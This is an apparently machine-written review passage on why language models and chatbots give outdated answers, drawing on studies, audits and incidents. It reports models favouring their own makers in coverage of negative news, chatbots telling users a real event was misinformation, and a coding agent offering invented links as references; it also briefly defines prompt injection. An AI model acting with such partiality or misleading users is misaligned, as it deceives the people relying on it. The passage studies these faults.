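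Larger tests find that models often apply a new guideline incompletely. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 real revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but included every clinically important part of it in only 77.9%. For Qwen 3 with 4 billion weights, the figures were 90.8% and 58.5%.

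Only 5.9% of the small model's answers kept outdated advice. Its other incomplete answers had faults such as leaving out a condition or giving the wrong strength of recommendation. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence reduced the outdated share to 4.3% but did not significantly increase the share of complete answers. Two physicians reviewed 300 of the answers and judged 144 incomplete, including 61 that they considered clinically incorrect.

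## Companies, people and public attitudes

Most studies of outdated answers use facts with a known date, such as a handover or a new guideline. Few studies directly test whether a model's opinion of an organisation or person lags behind events, and the closest one covers 22 celebrities. Larger studies tested models on company revenues and on public attitudes in dozens of countries. In most of these larger studies, models matched newer periods at least as well as older ones.

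### Celebrities and candidates

Tsuchida, Yokoyama and Utsuro (2025), in *Good/Evil Reputation Judgment of Celebrities by LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*, asked GPT-4o whether each of 22 celebrities, most of them Japanese, had done something illegal, something legal but unethical, something merely unpopular, or nothing particularly bad. The model's training data ran to October 2023.

Without any documents, GPT-4o judged 14 of the 22 people correctly. All eight errors were about people whose scandals came after the cutoff, and each time the model answered that the person had done nothing particularly bad. When given summaries of web pages about each person, it got 21 right.

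GPT-4o made no errors about scandals from before the cutoff. If old, favourable coverage usually outweighed newer criticism, it should have judged some of these people too favourably. But six of the 14 correct answers were about people with no scandal, so the evidence against within-cutoff lag comes from only eight people. An arrest is also close to a dated fact, so a model that has learned about it can give the right verdict, whereas a slow loss of trust has no single event to learn.

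Two studies of the 2024 US presidential election repeatedly asked models about the candidates over time. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) measured how strongly models associated various adjectives with each candidate and compared the averages before and after Kamala Harris's nomination in August. This design suits the study of reputations, but a shift within a few months would have to come from an update to the model, a web search or chance. Researchers would need to compare several generations of a model to find out whether training on newer text changes a reputation.

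*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared nine models' predictions of Harris's favourability with polls, and all nine were too high. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it well above 80%, while the polls showed roughly equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable views. Harris had never polled near 80%, so these estimates were not simply out of date. Models can evidently overestimate a public figure's popularity by a wide margin for reasons unrelated to time.

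### What models know about company revenues

*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 197,011 revenue figures from 17,621 companies listed in the United States. Each question named a company and a financial year between 1980 and 2022. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure and as a hallucination, or invented answer, if it was further off. Four models answered the full set, and three others, which cost more, answered questions on 200 companies per year.

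The models were more accurate about newer years. Llama 3, with 70 billion weights, gave the right 2017 revenue for 54% of companies but the right 1995 revenue for only 6%, although US companies' filings have been online since 1995. Accuracy was lower for 2021 and 2022 than for 2018 to 2020, much as it was lower for the latest events in the news tests. Apart from that dip, the results are the opposite of what we would expect if older text dominated.

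Models also answered more accurately about large companies. A tenfold increase in a company's stock market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4o mini. Models did better on companies that had more investors on the trading app Robinhood or whose filings were downloaded more often, and worse on companies whose filings were hard to read.

Like the correct answers, the invented ones were more common for large companies and recent years. The same tenfold increase in market value raised the odds of a wrong figure by a factor of 1.1 for GPT-4o and 1.8 for the small version of Llama 3. The models more often gave no figure for obscure companies. A model seems more likely to give a figure for a familiar company, even when it can't give the correct one.

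Some of these "invented" figures may be outdated ones. If a company grows by 15% a year, last year's revenue is 13% too low for this year and counts as a hallucination. At 4% growth, even a figure from two years ago is only 7.5% too low and counts as correct. Comparing each wrong answer with the company's revenue in neighbouring years would show how many were outdated, but Shah and colleagues did not report such a comparison. Every question named a year, so the study does not show which year's figure a model would give if the question named none.

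### Models compared with opinion surveys

Opinion surveys are closer to a dated record of reputation. The World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme have asked people in many countries the same questions for decades, including how much they trust particular kinds of institution. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) used these surveys to build 10,360 pairs, each made up of the same question asked in the same country in an older and a newer year. They asked six models to estimate the percentage of people who chose each answer in each year.

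To measure how far apart two sets of percentages are, they added up the answers from one end of the scale to the other and compared the running totals:

distance = sum of the gaps between running totals / (number of answer options − 1)

In Bangladesh, for example, people rated army rule as very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad. The running totals for the first three options were 1.0%, 6.8% and 29.9% in 1996, and 13.1%, 39.0% and 61.2% in 2018. The distance is the average of the gaps between the two years (0.121, 0.322 and 0.313), which is 0.25. Saha and colleagues classed a shift of 0.20 or more as very strong.

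They counted a model's estimate as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey for that year. To avoid testing models on countries and questions they knew nothing about, they kept only the three quarters of cases where a model's undated answer came closest to some year's survey. For the very strong shifts, the results were:

| Model | Both years accurate | Only the older year | Only the newer year |
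|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 11.5% | 31.1% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 26.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5% | 27.7% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 3.5, 35 billion | 10.4% | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 18.5% | 26.2% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.7% | 29.9% | 39.6% |

If models generally described older attitudes, their answers would have matched only the older survey more often than only the newer one. None of the six models showed this pattern, though Llama's difference is too small to mean much. This is good evidence against a general lag in attitudes, but it does not rule out a lag on particular questions, since GPT-5.4 matched only the older survey in more than a quarter of these pairs.

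Saha and colleagues also asked the questions without a year. The newest survey was the closest match in only 46 to 48% of cases, and they emphasise that more than half of the answers resembled an earlier year. But many questions had several earlier surveys and only one newest survey, so an earlier one could often be closest by chance, without any lag. For Llama 3.3, they compared the results with random matching. When there were two surveys, the newest was closest 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When there were three or more, it was closest 36.3% of the time, compared with 30.9% by chance. The model's default answers therefore leaned slightly towards the present. In most cases attitudes had changed little or moderately, so the surveys were similar and a small error could decide which was closest.

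The clearer fault is that the models' estimates changed too little between the two years. When attitudes had shifted very strongly, GPT-5.4's two estimates typically differed by only 26% of the real change, excluding pairs where it gave the same estimate twice. Moroccans' confidence in religious institutions and Egyptians' confidence in environmental organisations both changed substantially, but in each case Llama 3.3 gave the same estimate for both years.

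Naming the newer year hardly helped. Naming the older year helped after very strong shifts, but it reduced the average distance by only 0.03 to 0.05. In Hossain and colleagues' test, by contrast, giving a date often produced the name of a newer office-holder. One possible reason for the difference is that many pages link a name to a year, but few give the share of a population that held a certain view in that year.

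### A reported lag of several years

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) did report a lag in newer models. The researchers asked four models ten survey questions about 40 countries and used the answers to place each country on a map of cultural values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and participation.

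Averaged over the 36 countries that had moved noticeably, every model's undated answers matched the newest survey best, and the match worsened steadily for older ones. But when Daryani and colleagues found the closest survey for each country separately, it was on average several years older than the newest:

| Model | Countries where the newest survey was closest | Average distance behind the newest survey |
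|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 years |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 years |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | about 57% | 4.7 years |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | about 57% | 4.5 years |

These figures overstate the lag. A model cannot match a survey later than the newest one, so every error about the year counts as being behind. Of the 40 countries, 26 had three surveys and 14 had four. Picking a survey at random would put a model one survey behind on average in the first group and one and a half in the second, or about 1.2 overall. The four models were 0.7 to 1.0 surveys behind, which is better than random. Some countries may well have a real lag, but this kind of average cannot separate it from imprecision.

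The direction of the models' errors doesn't fit a simple lag either. Nearly all the countries had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a lag would make the models understate both changes. Three of the four models did place countries slightly too far towards tradition, but three of the four placed them too far towards self-expression.

The models did worst on reversals. In six countries, values had moved one way and then turned back. Even when the question included the year, the models reproduced both the turn and at least half of the movement in only 4 of 24 cases.

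Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, also found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 best matched the latest of three survey rounds, but they tested only countries that the models already represented fairly well. They suggest that post-training may have contributed, because the people who grade a model's answers hold present-day views. If so, a finished chatbot might not express an older attitude even if its pretraining text favours it.

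### Fame, language and loyalty

Fame, among other things, can skew a model's description of a company in ways that are easy to mistake for lag, as it can with former office-holders. The revenue test shows that how much a model has learned about a company depends strongly on the company's size, and large companies are often old. A chatbot that recommends a long-established bank over a newer rival may simply have learned more about the older bank.

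Chatbots' answers also depend on the language of the question. In *The Language Blind Spot*, Żatuchin (2026) asked three chatbots about 66 brands from eleven European countries, in twelve languages, including questions about which companies led an industry in a given country. For each brand, Żatuchin measured the share of answers that named it. Switching from English to the brand's home language raised this share by 80 percentage points for brands known mainly in their own region and by 15 points for international ones. Someone asking in English could therefore conclude that a chatbot lacked information about a local company's rise, when it would have readily named the company if asked in Lithuanian.

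The answers were also most critical in English and most positive in Estonian, but that finding is less secure. The software that scored tone tends to rate long, list-like answers as negative, and the English answers were longer. All three chatbots searched the web, so the differences may come from the pages they found rather than from training. Żatuchin collected the main data over two months and did not compare them with human opinion. Żatuchin is also affiliated with Rankfor.AI, a company that has its own index of how brands appear in AI answers.

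Models may also favour the company that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven AI companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different requests. These included summarising the story and judging whether it was a reason to boycott the company or replace its leaders. Other models scored how favourable each answer was.

Finke and Casper estimated how much more favourable a company's models were towards stories about that company, after adjusting for how bad each story was and how favourable each model was in general. On their scale, 0 means no partiality, and 1 would mean that a model was always as favourable as possible to its maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else.

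| Company | Partiality towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

Only the first four results are statistically significant. Adjusting for whether a story came before or after each model's cutoff barely changed the results, so outdated knowledge does not explain the partiality. Nearly all the requests included the full article, which also makes outdated knowledge a less likely explanation.

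The cause of the bias is unknown. Finke and Casper suggest that a company may train its models to protect the company's reputation, that the bias may be a side effect of other training choices, or that a model may develop it by itself. In a study of lag, a flattering answer about xAI would be weak evidence of an outdated picture if it came from Grok, which xAI makes, and stronger evidence if it came from a Google model.

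Missing knowledge and partiality can also occur together. Models' answers sometimes expressed doubt that a story was real, particularly when it had broken after the model's cutoff. A keyword search flagged such doubts in 22% of the Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. A model may therefore reject bad news that was missing from its training data, even when the user supplies the article.

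### A test that would isolate lag

To isolate lag, researchers could compare organisations whose standing has changed with similar ones whose standing has not. They would match each pair on industry, country, size and how much was written about them before the change. For example, they could pair a hospital that lost public trust in 2023 with one of similar size and fame that kept it. The unchanged organisations are necessary because models also describe changes that never happened. In Saha and colleagues' study, models did this in 30 to 36% of cases where attitudes had stayed the same.

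The researchers would first need a dated measure of public standing that does not depend on any model, such as a yearly survey of trust. Social media can provide a rougher measure. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked Reddit comments about AI companies. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the positive share for Anthropic rose from roughly 20% to 35% and the negative share fell from 49% to 27%, while discussion of OpenAI and Google became more negative. However, Reddit users are not typical of the public, and AI companies are awkward subjects because some models favour their makers.

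The next step is to put the same questions to several generations of a model, including one whose training ended before the change. The share of the real change that a later model has picked up would be:

share captured = (model's change for the affected organisation − model's change for its match) / (surveyed change for the affected organisation − surveyed change for its match)

Suppose surveys rate the affected hospital and its match at 70 out of 100 before the change. Afterwards the affected hospital falls to 40, while its match stays at 70. The older model rates both at 70, and the newer model rates the affected hospital at 61 and its match at 71. The newer model therefore captures (−9 − 1) / (−30 − 0) = 0.33, or a third, of the change in survey ratings. Subtracting the match's change removes any general shift in tone between the two models.

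A low share would not prove lag by itself, because several other faults would also make a declining organisation look too good. Including organisations that have improved would help to tell them apart:

| Explanation | Organisations that declined | Organisations that improved | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Rated too high | Rated too low | Ratings for the earlier year are accurate, and current ratings improve in later generations |
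| Estimates that change too little | Rated too high | Rated too low | Ratings for the earlier year are wrong too, being too close to the present |
| General flattery | Rated too high | Rated too high | Unchanged organisations are also rated too high |
| Partiality to the maker | Rated too high by the maker's models | Rated too high by the maker's models | Other developers' models give lower ratings |

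Each question would need an undated version, a version that names a year before the change, and one that names a year after it. If a model rates the hospital at 65 by default but at 45 when the question specifies 2026, it has learned about the decline but does not fully use it. If both answers are 65, the researchers should ask the model what happened at the hospital in 2023. A model that can't describe the events may never have learned about them, but one that describes them accurately and still gives the old rating would clearly show within-cutoff lag.

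Web search has to be off for these questions. *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026) points out that an answer about a brand may reflect what the model learned in training, what it just retrieved, or both. The researchers could repeat the test with search on to see how much of the lag users would encounter. They would also need to ask in both English and the organisation's home language.

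For models with public training data, such as Olmo 3, the researchers could also count the documents about each organisation from before and after the change, and how many were favourable. If the balance of text causes the lag, models should capture less of the change where newer documents make up 10% of the total than where they make up half. An equal lag in both groups would suggest another cause, such as post-training. Missing dates in web data would make these counts approximate, so choosing organisations with very different proportions of new text would help.

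The choice of organisations could easily bias the result, because a sample of famous scandals would probably show less lag than a sample of quiet declines. The researchers should therefore select cases from the survey record before seeing any model's answers. They should also use changes that happened at least a year before the cutoff, so that sparse coverage of the final months is not mistaken for a bias toward older text.

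## Outdated answers in public chatbots and software agents

The hospital test needs web search to be off, but most people use chatbots that can search. The weights are only one possible source of an outdated answer there. The software may not have searched, it may have found an old page, or the model may have misread a current one.

### An audit of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits of chatbot news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, working in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

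| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Many of these problems are unrelated to outdated information. Sourcing problems, which explain most of Gemini's poor result, include correct answers with a missing or irrelevant link. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, at 18 to 22% of answers. The EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common faults but did not count outdated answers separately. Since the accuracy figure also covers misquotations and ordinary mistakes, seriously outdated answers were probably well below one in five. The raters worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience, and they knew which assistant had written each answer or could often guess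 from its style.

In the last days of May, broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini "Who is the Pope?" Each chatbot gave at least one broadcaster the name of Pope Francis, who had died on April 21 and been succeeded by Leo XIV. The errors probably had different causes. Copilot's answer included the date of Francis's death and a link to the Dutch Wikipedia article about him, so the product had found current information, but the model did not conclude that he was no longer pope. Gemini gave no links and advised the user to look on the Dutch broadcaster's website, which suggests that it had not searched.

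ChatGPT cited a page from Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, and an irrelevant Wikipedia article about Yle itself. The audit may have contributed to this error. It accompanied each question with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would add, and the word "Yle" could have steered the search towards pages about Yle.

The assistants named other former office-holders as current. ChatGPT called Olaf Scholz chancellor of Germany weeks after he had left office, and Jens Stoltenberg secretary general of NATO about eight months after he had left. Gemini called Paul Van Tigchelt the Belgian justice minister. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 result instead of the May 2025 one. A question without a date fits both elections, much as "the most recent Summer Olympics" fitted several host cities in the tests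 of small models.

In some cases, the outdated answer clearly came from the cited page. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Asked what NATO does, it relied on an article from 2014 and a video from 2022. These pages may have been accurate when the broadcasters published them, but a model with newer weights could still have repeated their outdated information.

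Gemini made the opposite error in an answer for Radio France. Six months after the election, it described a second Trump term as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Yle's journalists also noticed that the assistants combined articles from different dates. An answer that combines an early death toll with a later account of the rescue may describe a situation that never existed.

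The questions that caused the most trouble were often about changing events. 47% of answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup. But the rate was also 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which is difficult because it requires weighing opinions. Outdated information therefore explains only part of the gap between fast-moving and settled subjects.

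### Signs of improvement

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In its own results, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance alone could explain the improvement in accuracy, but not the overall improvement. ChatGPT used GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve. The rounds aren't fully comparable, because the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first and free versions in the second.

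The assistants also refused fewer questions, down from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% (17 of 3,113) across the international audit. The EBU cites a similar finding from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In its tests, chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025. Refusing a question avoids giving an outdated answer, so a product that answers every question will make more errors unless its searches for current information also improve.

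These results are now about a year and a half old. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from the German international broadcaster DW, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, however, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. It also reported that 10% of people use chatbots for news, up from about 7% the year before.

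Newer audits measure other kinds of error. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots debunked most of them and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement. Both articles are consistent with an improvement in factual accuracy since 2025. However, neither test counted how often chatbots named former office-holders as current, and a chatbot that recognises long-running propaganda can still miss a recent resignation.

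### Chatbots that denied the news from Venezuela

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT and Perplexity got the news wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and social media.

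*Wired* called the errors expected behaviour, because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). They put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the weights cannot explain why the answers differed. The Tow Center attributes the difference to ChatGPT's inconsistency about when to search. Searching costs money and slows the answer down, so companies use automatic rules, which they do not publish, to decide when it is worthwhile.

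This argument is convincing about the weights but less so about the search. The Tow Center could not see whether ChatGPT had searched on January 3. Far more coverage was available two days later, and a search in the first hours might have returned mainly older pages about sanctions and threats. OpenAI could also have adjusted the product during those two days. But two rival products answered correctly at the time, so the news was available to software that searched for it.

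Perplexity's error looks different because its answer seems to have drawn on information that was only weeks or months old. It stated that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". The information could have come from a recently trained model or from pages that a search returned. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which the Tow Center took to mean that it spent less computing power on the answer. Such explanations from companies, which can see their own records, are rare, but this one covers only one question.

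ChatGPT's error may have required both old weights and a missing search, since either training the model that week or searching successfully would have prevented it. The Tow Center therefore treats the choice of which to blame as partly a question of responsibility. Companies advertise search as the way their products stay current, and users can't see the rules that decide whether it runs. On this view, users shouldn't be the ones responsible for remembering the training cutoff.

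The tone of the answers was a separate fault. Both chatbots suggested that the user had fallen for misinformation, when they could have answered that they had no information about a capture. The EBU's audit contains a milder example from June 2025, when a user asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini's answer called this a misconception, perhaps from a science fiction film, and added, correctly, that no astronauts were currently stranded. But the question was about two astronauts who had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of a planned eight days.

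### Gemini and the current year

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model kept giving the year as 2024. When Karpathy gave it news articles, images and search results from 2025, its replies called them AI-generated fakes. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. Once it was on, the model retrieved the same news and gave the year as 2025.

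The missing search does not fully explain this case, because the model already had current documents in its input. The main difference was that the later documents came from its own tool rather than from a user. It may be reasonable for a model to weight search results more heavily than pasted text, which anybody could have written. Still, the account describes a single conversation, and switching on the tool may also have changed the model's instructions.

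Gemini 3 could have trouble with the date even when its search tool worked. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from early 2026, quotes the reasoning Gemini displayed before its answers. When asked who led the Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had treated the search results as possible satire or an "alternate reality" because they carried dates from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. In another case, it treated the newer AI models named in its search results as speculation.

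Part of this looks like a within-cutoff lag. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, two months after Trump and Vance won the election. The model also did well on the test questions about 2024 news, so it had probably learned the election result, yet it still treated a page that assumed this result as fictional. The 2026 dates may have prompted this, with the election added only as further evidence, but the few quoted passages aren't enough to tell.

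According to the post, the answers were nearly always reasonable, but the model used extra computing on elaborate theories about tests and simulations. An audit that rates only final answers, as the EBU's did, would give the model full marks on the Hegseth question. One reader of the post wondered whether Google had made the model too suspicious while training it to resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone puts text in a document to try to take control of a model. That is a guess, but it would explain why the model was similarly distrustful of surprising news and planted instructions.

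Users had noticed something similar with an earlier version. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the consumer app but gave the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another user attributes this to the app's additional tools. The shared model name suggests but does not prove that both products ran the same weights. If they did, the difference came from the software around the model. Telling a model the date may also correct less than it seems to, since an instruction about the year hardly changed the verb tenses that a small OLMo 2 model used.

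### America.gov and the "former President"

On September 29, 2026, the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov that is meant to answer from official sources. When a user asked whether a president had ever been criminally indicted, the chatbot's answer referred to "former President Donald J. Trump", according to Raw Story's *Trump's ‘woke’ government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026). Trump was in office and spoke at the launch that day.

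The quotation comes from a screenshot that MeidasTouch, a media outlet critical of Trump, posted on X. Three Associated Press reporters tested the site, and their article, *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (ABC News, 2026), is a stronger source. It confirms that the chatbot contradicted Trump on several subjects but does not mention the "former President" wording, so the evidence for that phrase is still the screenshot.

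If the screenshot is genuine, the chatbot may have copied wording that was correct when its source was written. Prosecutors indicted Trump in 2023, between his two terms, and an official record from that year would probably have called him a former president. Copying such a record would produce the error even if the model had no outdated belief. The reporters' test gives this explanation some support, because the chatbot's answer about a third term that same day included Trump's wins in the 2016 and 2024 elections. The system therefore had the newer information in some form.

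The same words could also have come from the model's weights. News articles from 2021 to 2024 routinely used the phrase "former President Trump", and a question about indictments relates to that period. A model whose training data covered the 2024 election could still repeat that wording. Deciding between these explanations would require seeing which documents the chatbot had retrieved.

In another answer, the chatbot described the Pentagon as the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an executive order in 2025 to rebrand the department as the Department of War. Whether that answer is outdated depends on whether the reader goes by the order or by the name in older statutes. Gemini and America.gov differed over the same institution, but neither answer shows much about the age of the model behind it.

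The chatbot soon changed, so repeating the question about indictments would have tested a different system from the one in the screenshot. While Trump was still speaking, the site began to reply that it could not answer political questions, including ones about the 2020 election and Trump's impeachments. The White House said the chatbot would be updated (Raw Story, *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'*, 2026). A day later, some users got answers about the 2020 election and others got refusals (Lotz, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, 2026). The chatbot still contradicted Trump on some other subjects (The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026).

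### Why a screenshot rarely shows the cause

The chance that a product with search gives an outdated answer has two parts:

P(outdated) = P(search) × P(outdated | search) + P(no search) × P(outdated | no search)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot searches for 90% of questions about recent changes, and that its answers are outdated 3% of the time when it searches and 70% of the time when it does not. In total, 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.097, or 9.7%, of its answers are outdated, and missing searches account for 72% of those. If the company improves the rules so that the chatbot searches 99% of the time, the total falls to 3.7%, and 81% of the outdated answers come from cases where it did search. The most likely cause of an outdated answer in a screenshot therefore depends on the search rate, which companies do not disclose.

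The product's own records would usually settle the matter. Repeating the question with a current page in the input would help as well:

| Cause | What the records would show | Result with a current page supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No search | No query | Usually correct |
| Old page retrieved | A query and a page from before the change | Correct if the model favours the newer page |
| Current page misread | A query and a page with the new information | May still be wrong |

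Outsiders rarely have these records. The links under an answer are a partial substitute, but the EBU found significant sourcing problems in nearly a third of answers, including links to pages that did not contain the claim. Screenshots may also leave out earlier messages in the conversation. People post answers that amuse or annoy them, while routine correct answers get no attention, so incidents can show that an error is possible, but audits are better for estimating how often it happens.

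### Old functions and familiar tools in code

Software offers clearer cases, because developers record when each function changed. For years, Python programmers used a function called append to add rows to a table in the data library pandas. The pandas developers deprecated it in January 2022, meaning that people should stop using it, and removed it in April 2023. A model that learned from a decade of tutorials may still write append, although its training data also contain the announcement and the replacement, concat. That would be the same kind of within-cutoff lag as naming a former chief executive.

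Whether the old function is wrong depends on the project. In pandas 1.3, append works and is a reasonable choice, but in version 2.0 it causes an error. A fair test of a coding model must therefore specify the installed version, run the code and check the result. It should also include tasks where the older function is the right one. Otherwise, a model that always wrote the newest code would get a perfect score even though its code could fail in older projects.

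An agent that can run code has an advantage over a chatbot that describes a company. When the agent uses append with the current library, it gets the newer information from an error message within seconds, without searching for it, and can correct the line. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the same line would have worked and produced only a warning, which an agent could easily overlook.

Security problems may produce no error message. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, that let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. If a coding model copies the number of an affected version, such as 2.14.1, from an old example, the program can build and pass its tests and still be open to attack. Many package managers and company scanners would flag the version, so the danger is greatest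 in small projects without them. This example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often such harm occurs.

A model's preference for familiar tools is harder to judge than its use of an old function. Suppose a user asks for a small website, and the model picks a framework that was popular in 2019 over one that became popular in 2025. The choice may reflect outdated information about which is better. But the model's training data also contains many more examples of the older framework, so the model may make fewer mistakes with it, in which case the older framework could serve the user well. Researchers could test these explanations by having the model complete the same tasks with each framework. If it does equally well with both and still recommends the older one as the modern standard, its familiarity with that framework does little to justify the recommendation.

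### From an outdated premise to an action

An agent can act on an outdated answer by changing a file or an order. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another post on Google's developer forum, describes a small example. The user was converting a website to Markdown, a simple text format, with Gemini in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The agent offered to add links to support some of the site's claims about a war, but all the links the user checked led to missing pages. The agent said it had taken 2026 to be in the future.

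The agent probably started from the premise that the events of 2026 had not happened, then produced addresses without looking for real articles and offered them as references. The post does not record the agent's tool use, so the missing search is an inference, but a search would normally have returned addresses that worked. When the user asked the Gemini app instead, it gave several current links.

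The user suspected that Google had trained the coding model differently. A simpler possibility is that the app searched and the coding agent did not. The agent might have invented the link even without the outdated premise, because models also invent links about events they know well. A model's explanation of its own error is also weak evidence of what caused it. The agent could easily have caught the mistake by checking the date on the computer's clock, or by opening each link before offering it and finding that the page did not exist.

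The user checked the links, so the harm in this case was some wasted time. If the links had gone straight onto the site, readers would have found claims about a war with references that led nowhere. In the other incidents, the demonstrated harm was mostly false or confusing information: a former office-holder presented as current, a real event denied, or a user wrongly told they had been misled. None of these accounts describes someone who lost money or a job because an agent acted on an outdated premise.

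Of the possible risks from outdated answers, bad legal advice comes closest to being documented. In the EBU's audit, Perplexity's answer was that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor expressly permits it. Gemini's answer was that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in the UK, but the change applied to sale and supply. Either answer could lead someone to make a bad decision. However, the EBU does not attribute these errors to old information, and the Czech answer may never have been right. To show that outdated information causes harm, a study would have to use laws that had changed and check whether the wrong advice matched the earlier version.

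Current prices are easy to supply, and trading software will normally have them. Karpathy's session suggests what can happen without them. Gemini's replies treated it as astonishing news that the chip company Nvidia was worth $4.54 trillion. A model working only from memory might take such a price for an error or a bubble. Mixing a current price with an older figure could cause subtler mistakes. If a company's sales grew 15% last year and an agent divides today's market value by sales from the year before, the company will look 15% more expensive than it is.

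If a purchasing agent tried to order a product that no longer existed, the order would probably fail and reveal the error, but an order from a supplier that had become unreliable would go through as usual, so the error might go unnoticed. Hiring software could make a similar unnoticed error if it scored applicants partly by the standing of their former employers or universities. Someone who joined a laboratory after it had recovered from a scandal might get a lower score, and neither the applicant nor the recruiter would see why. An employer could test for this by submitting the same CV several times with only the institution's name changed, then repeating the test with a current description of each institution attached. If the descriptions changed the ranking, the original scores had depended at least partly on what information the model had or lacked about the institutions.

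## Retraining and editing a model to replace old beliefs

Attaching a current description of a university to a CV helps with that CV but doesn't change the model's weights, so the next person who asks about the university without attaching one may get the old description. Fine-tuning towards a target year, as in the Llama 2 test, can bring out newer answers that a model has already learned. Developers have to train the model on different text or alter its weights directly to teach it new answers. Both approaches have had some success in updating who holds an office, but there is very little evidence on whether they can update reputations.

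### Training with dates attached

Dhingra and colleagues tried to prevent averaging by writing the year in front of every training example, in the form "year: 2018". A statement that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers then no longer conflicts with one that he plays for the Lakers, because each follows a different year. They started from T5, an older Google model with 737 million weights, and trained it further on news articles from 2010 to 2018. In each example they hid a name or a date for the model to fill in. They trained a second model the same way but without the years.

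Both models then completed sentences about office-holders, employers and sports teams, and sentences from news articles. The scores are F1, the measure of shared words, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Test sentences | Trained without years | Trained with years |
|---|---|---|
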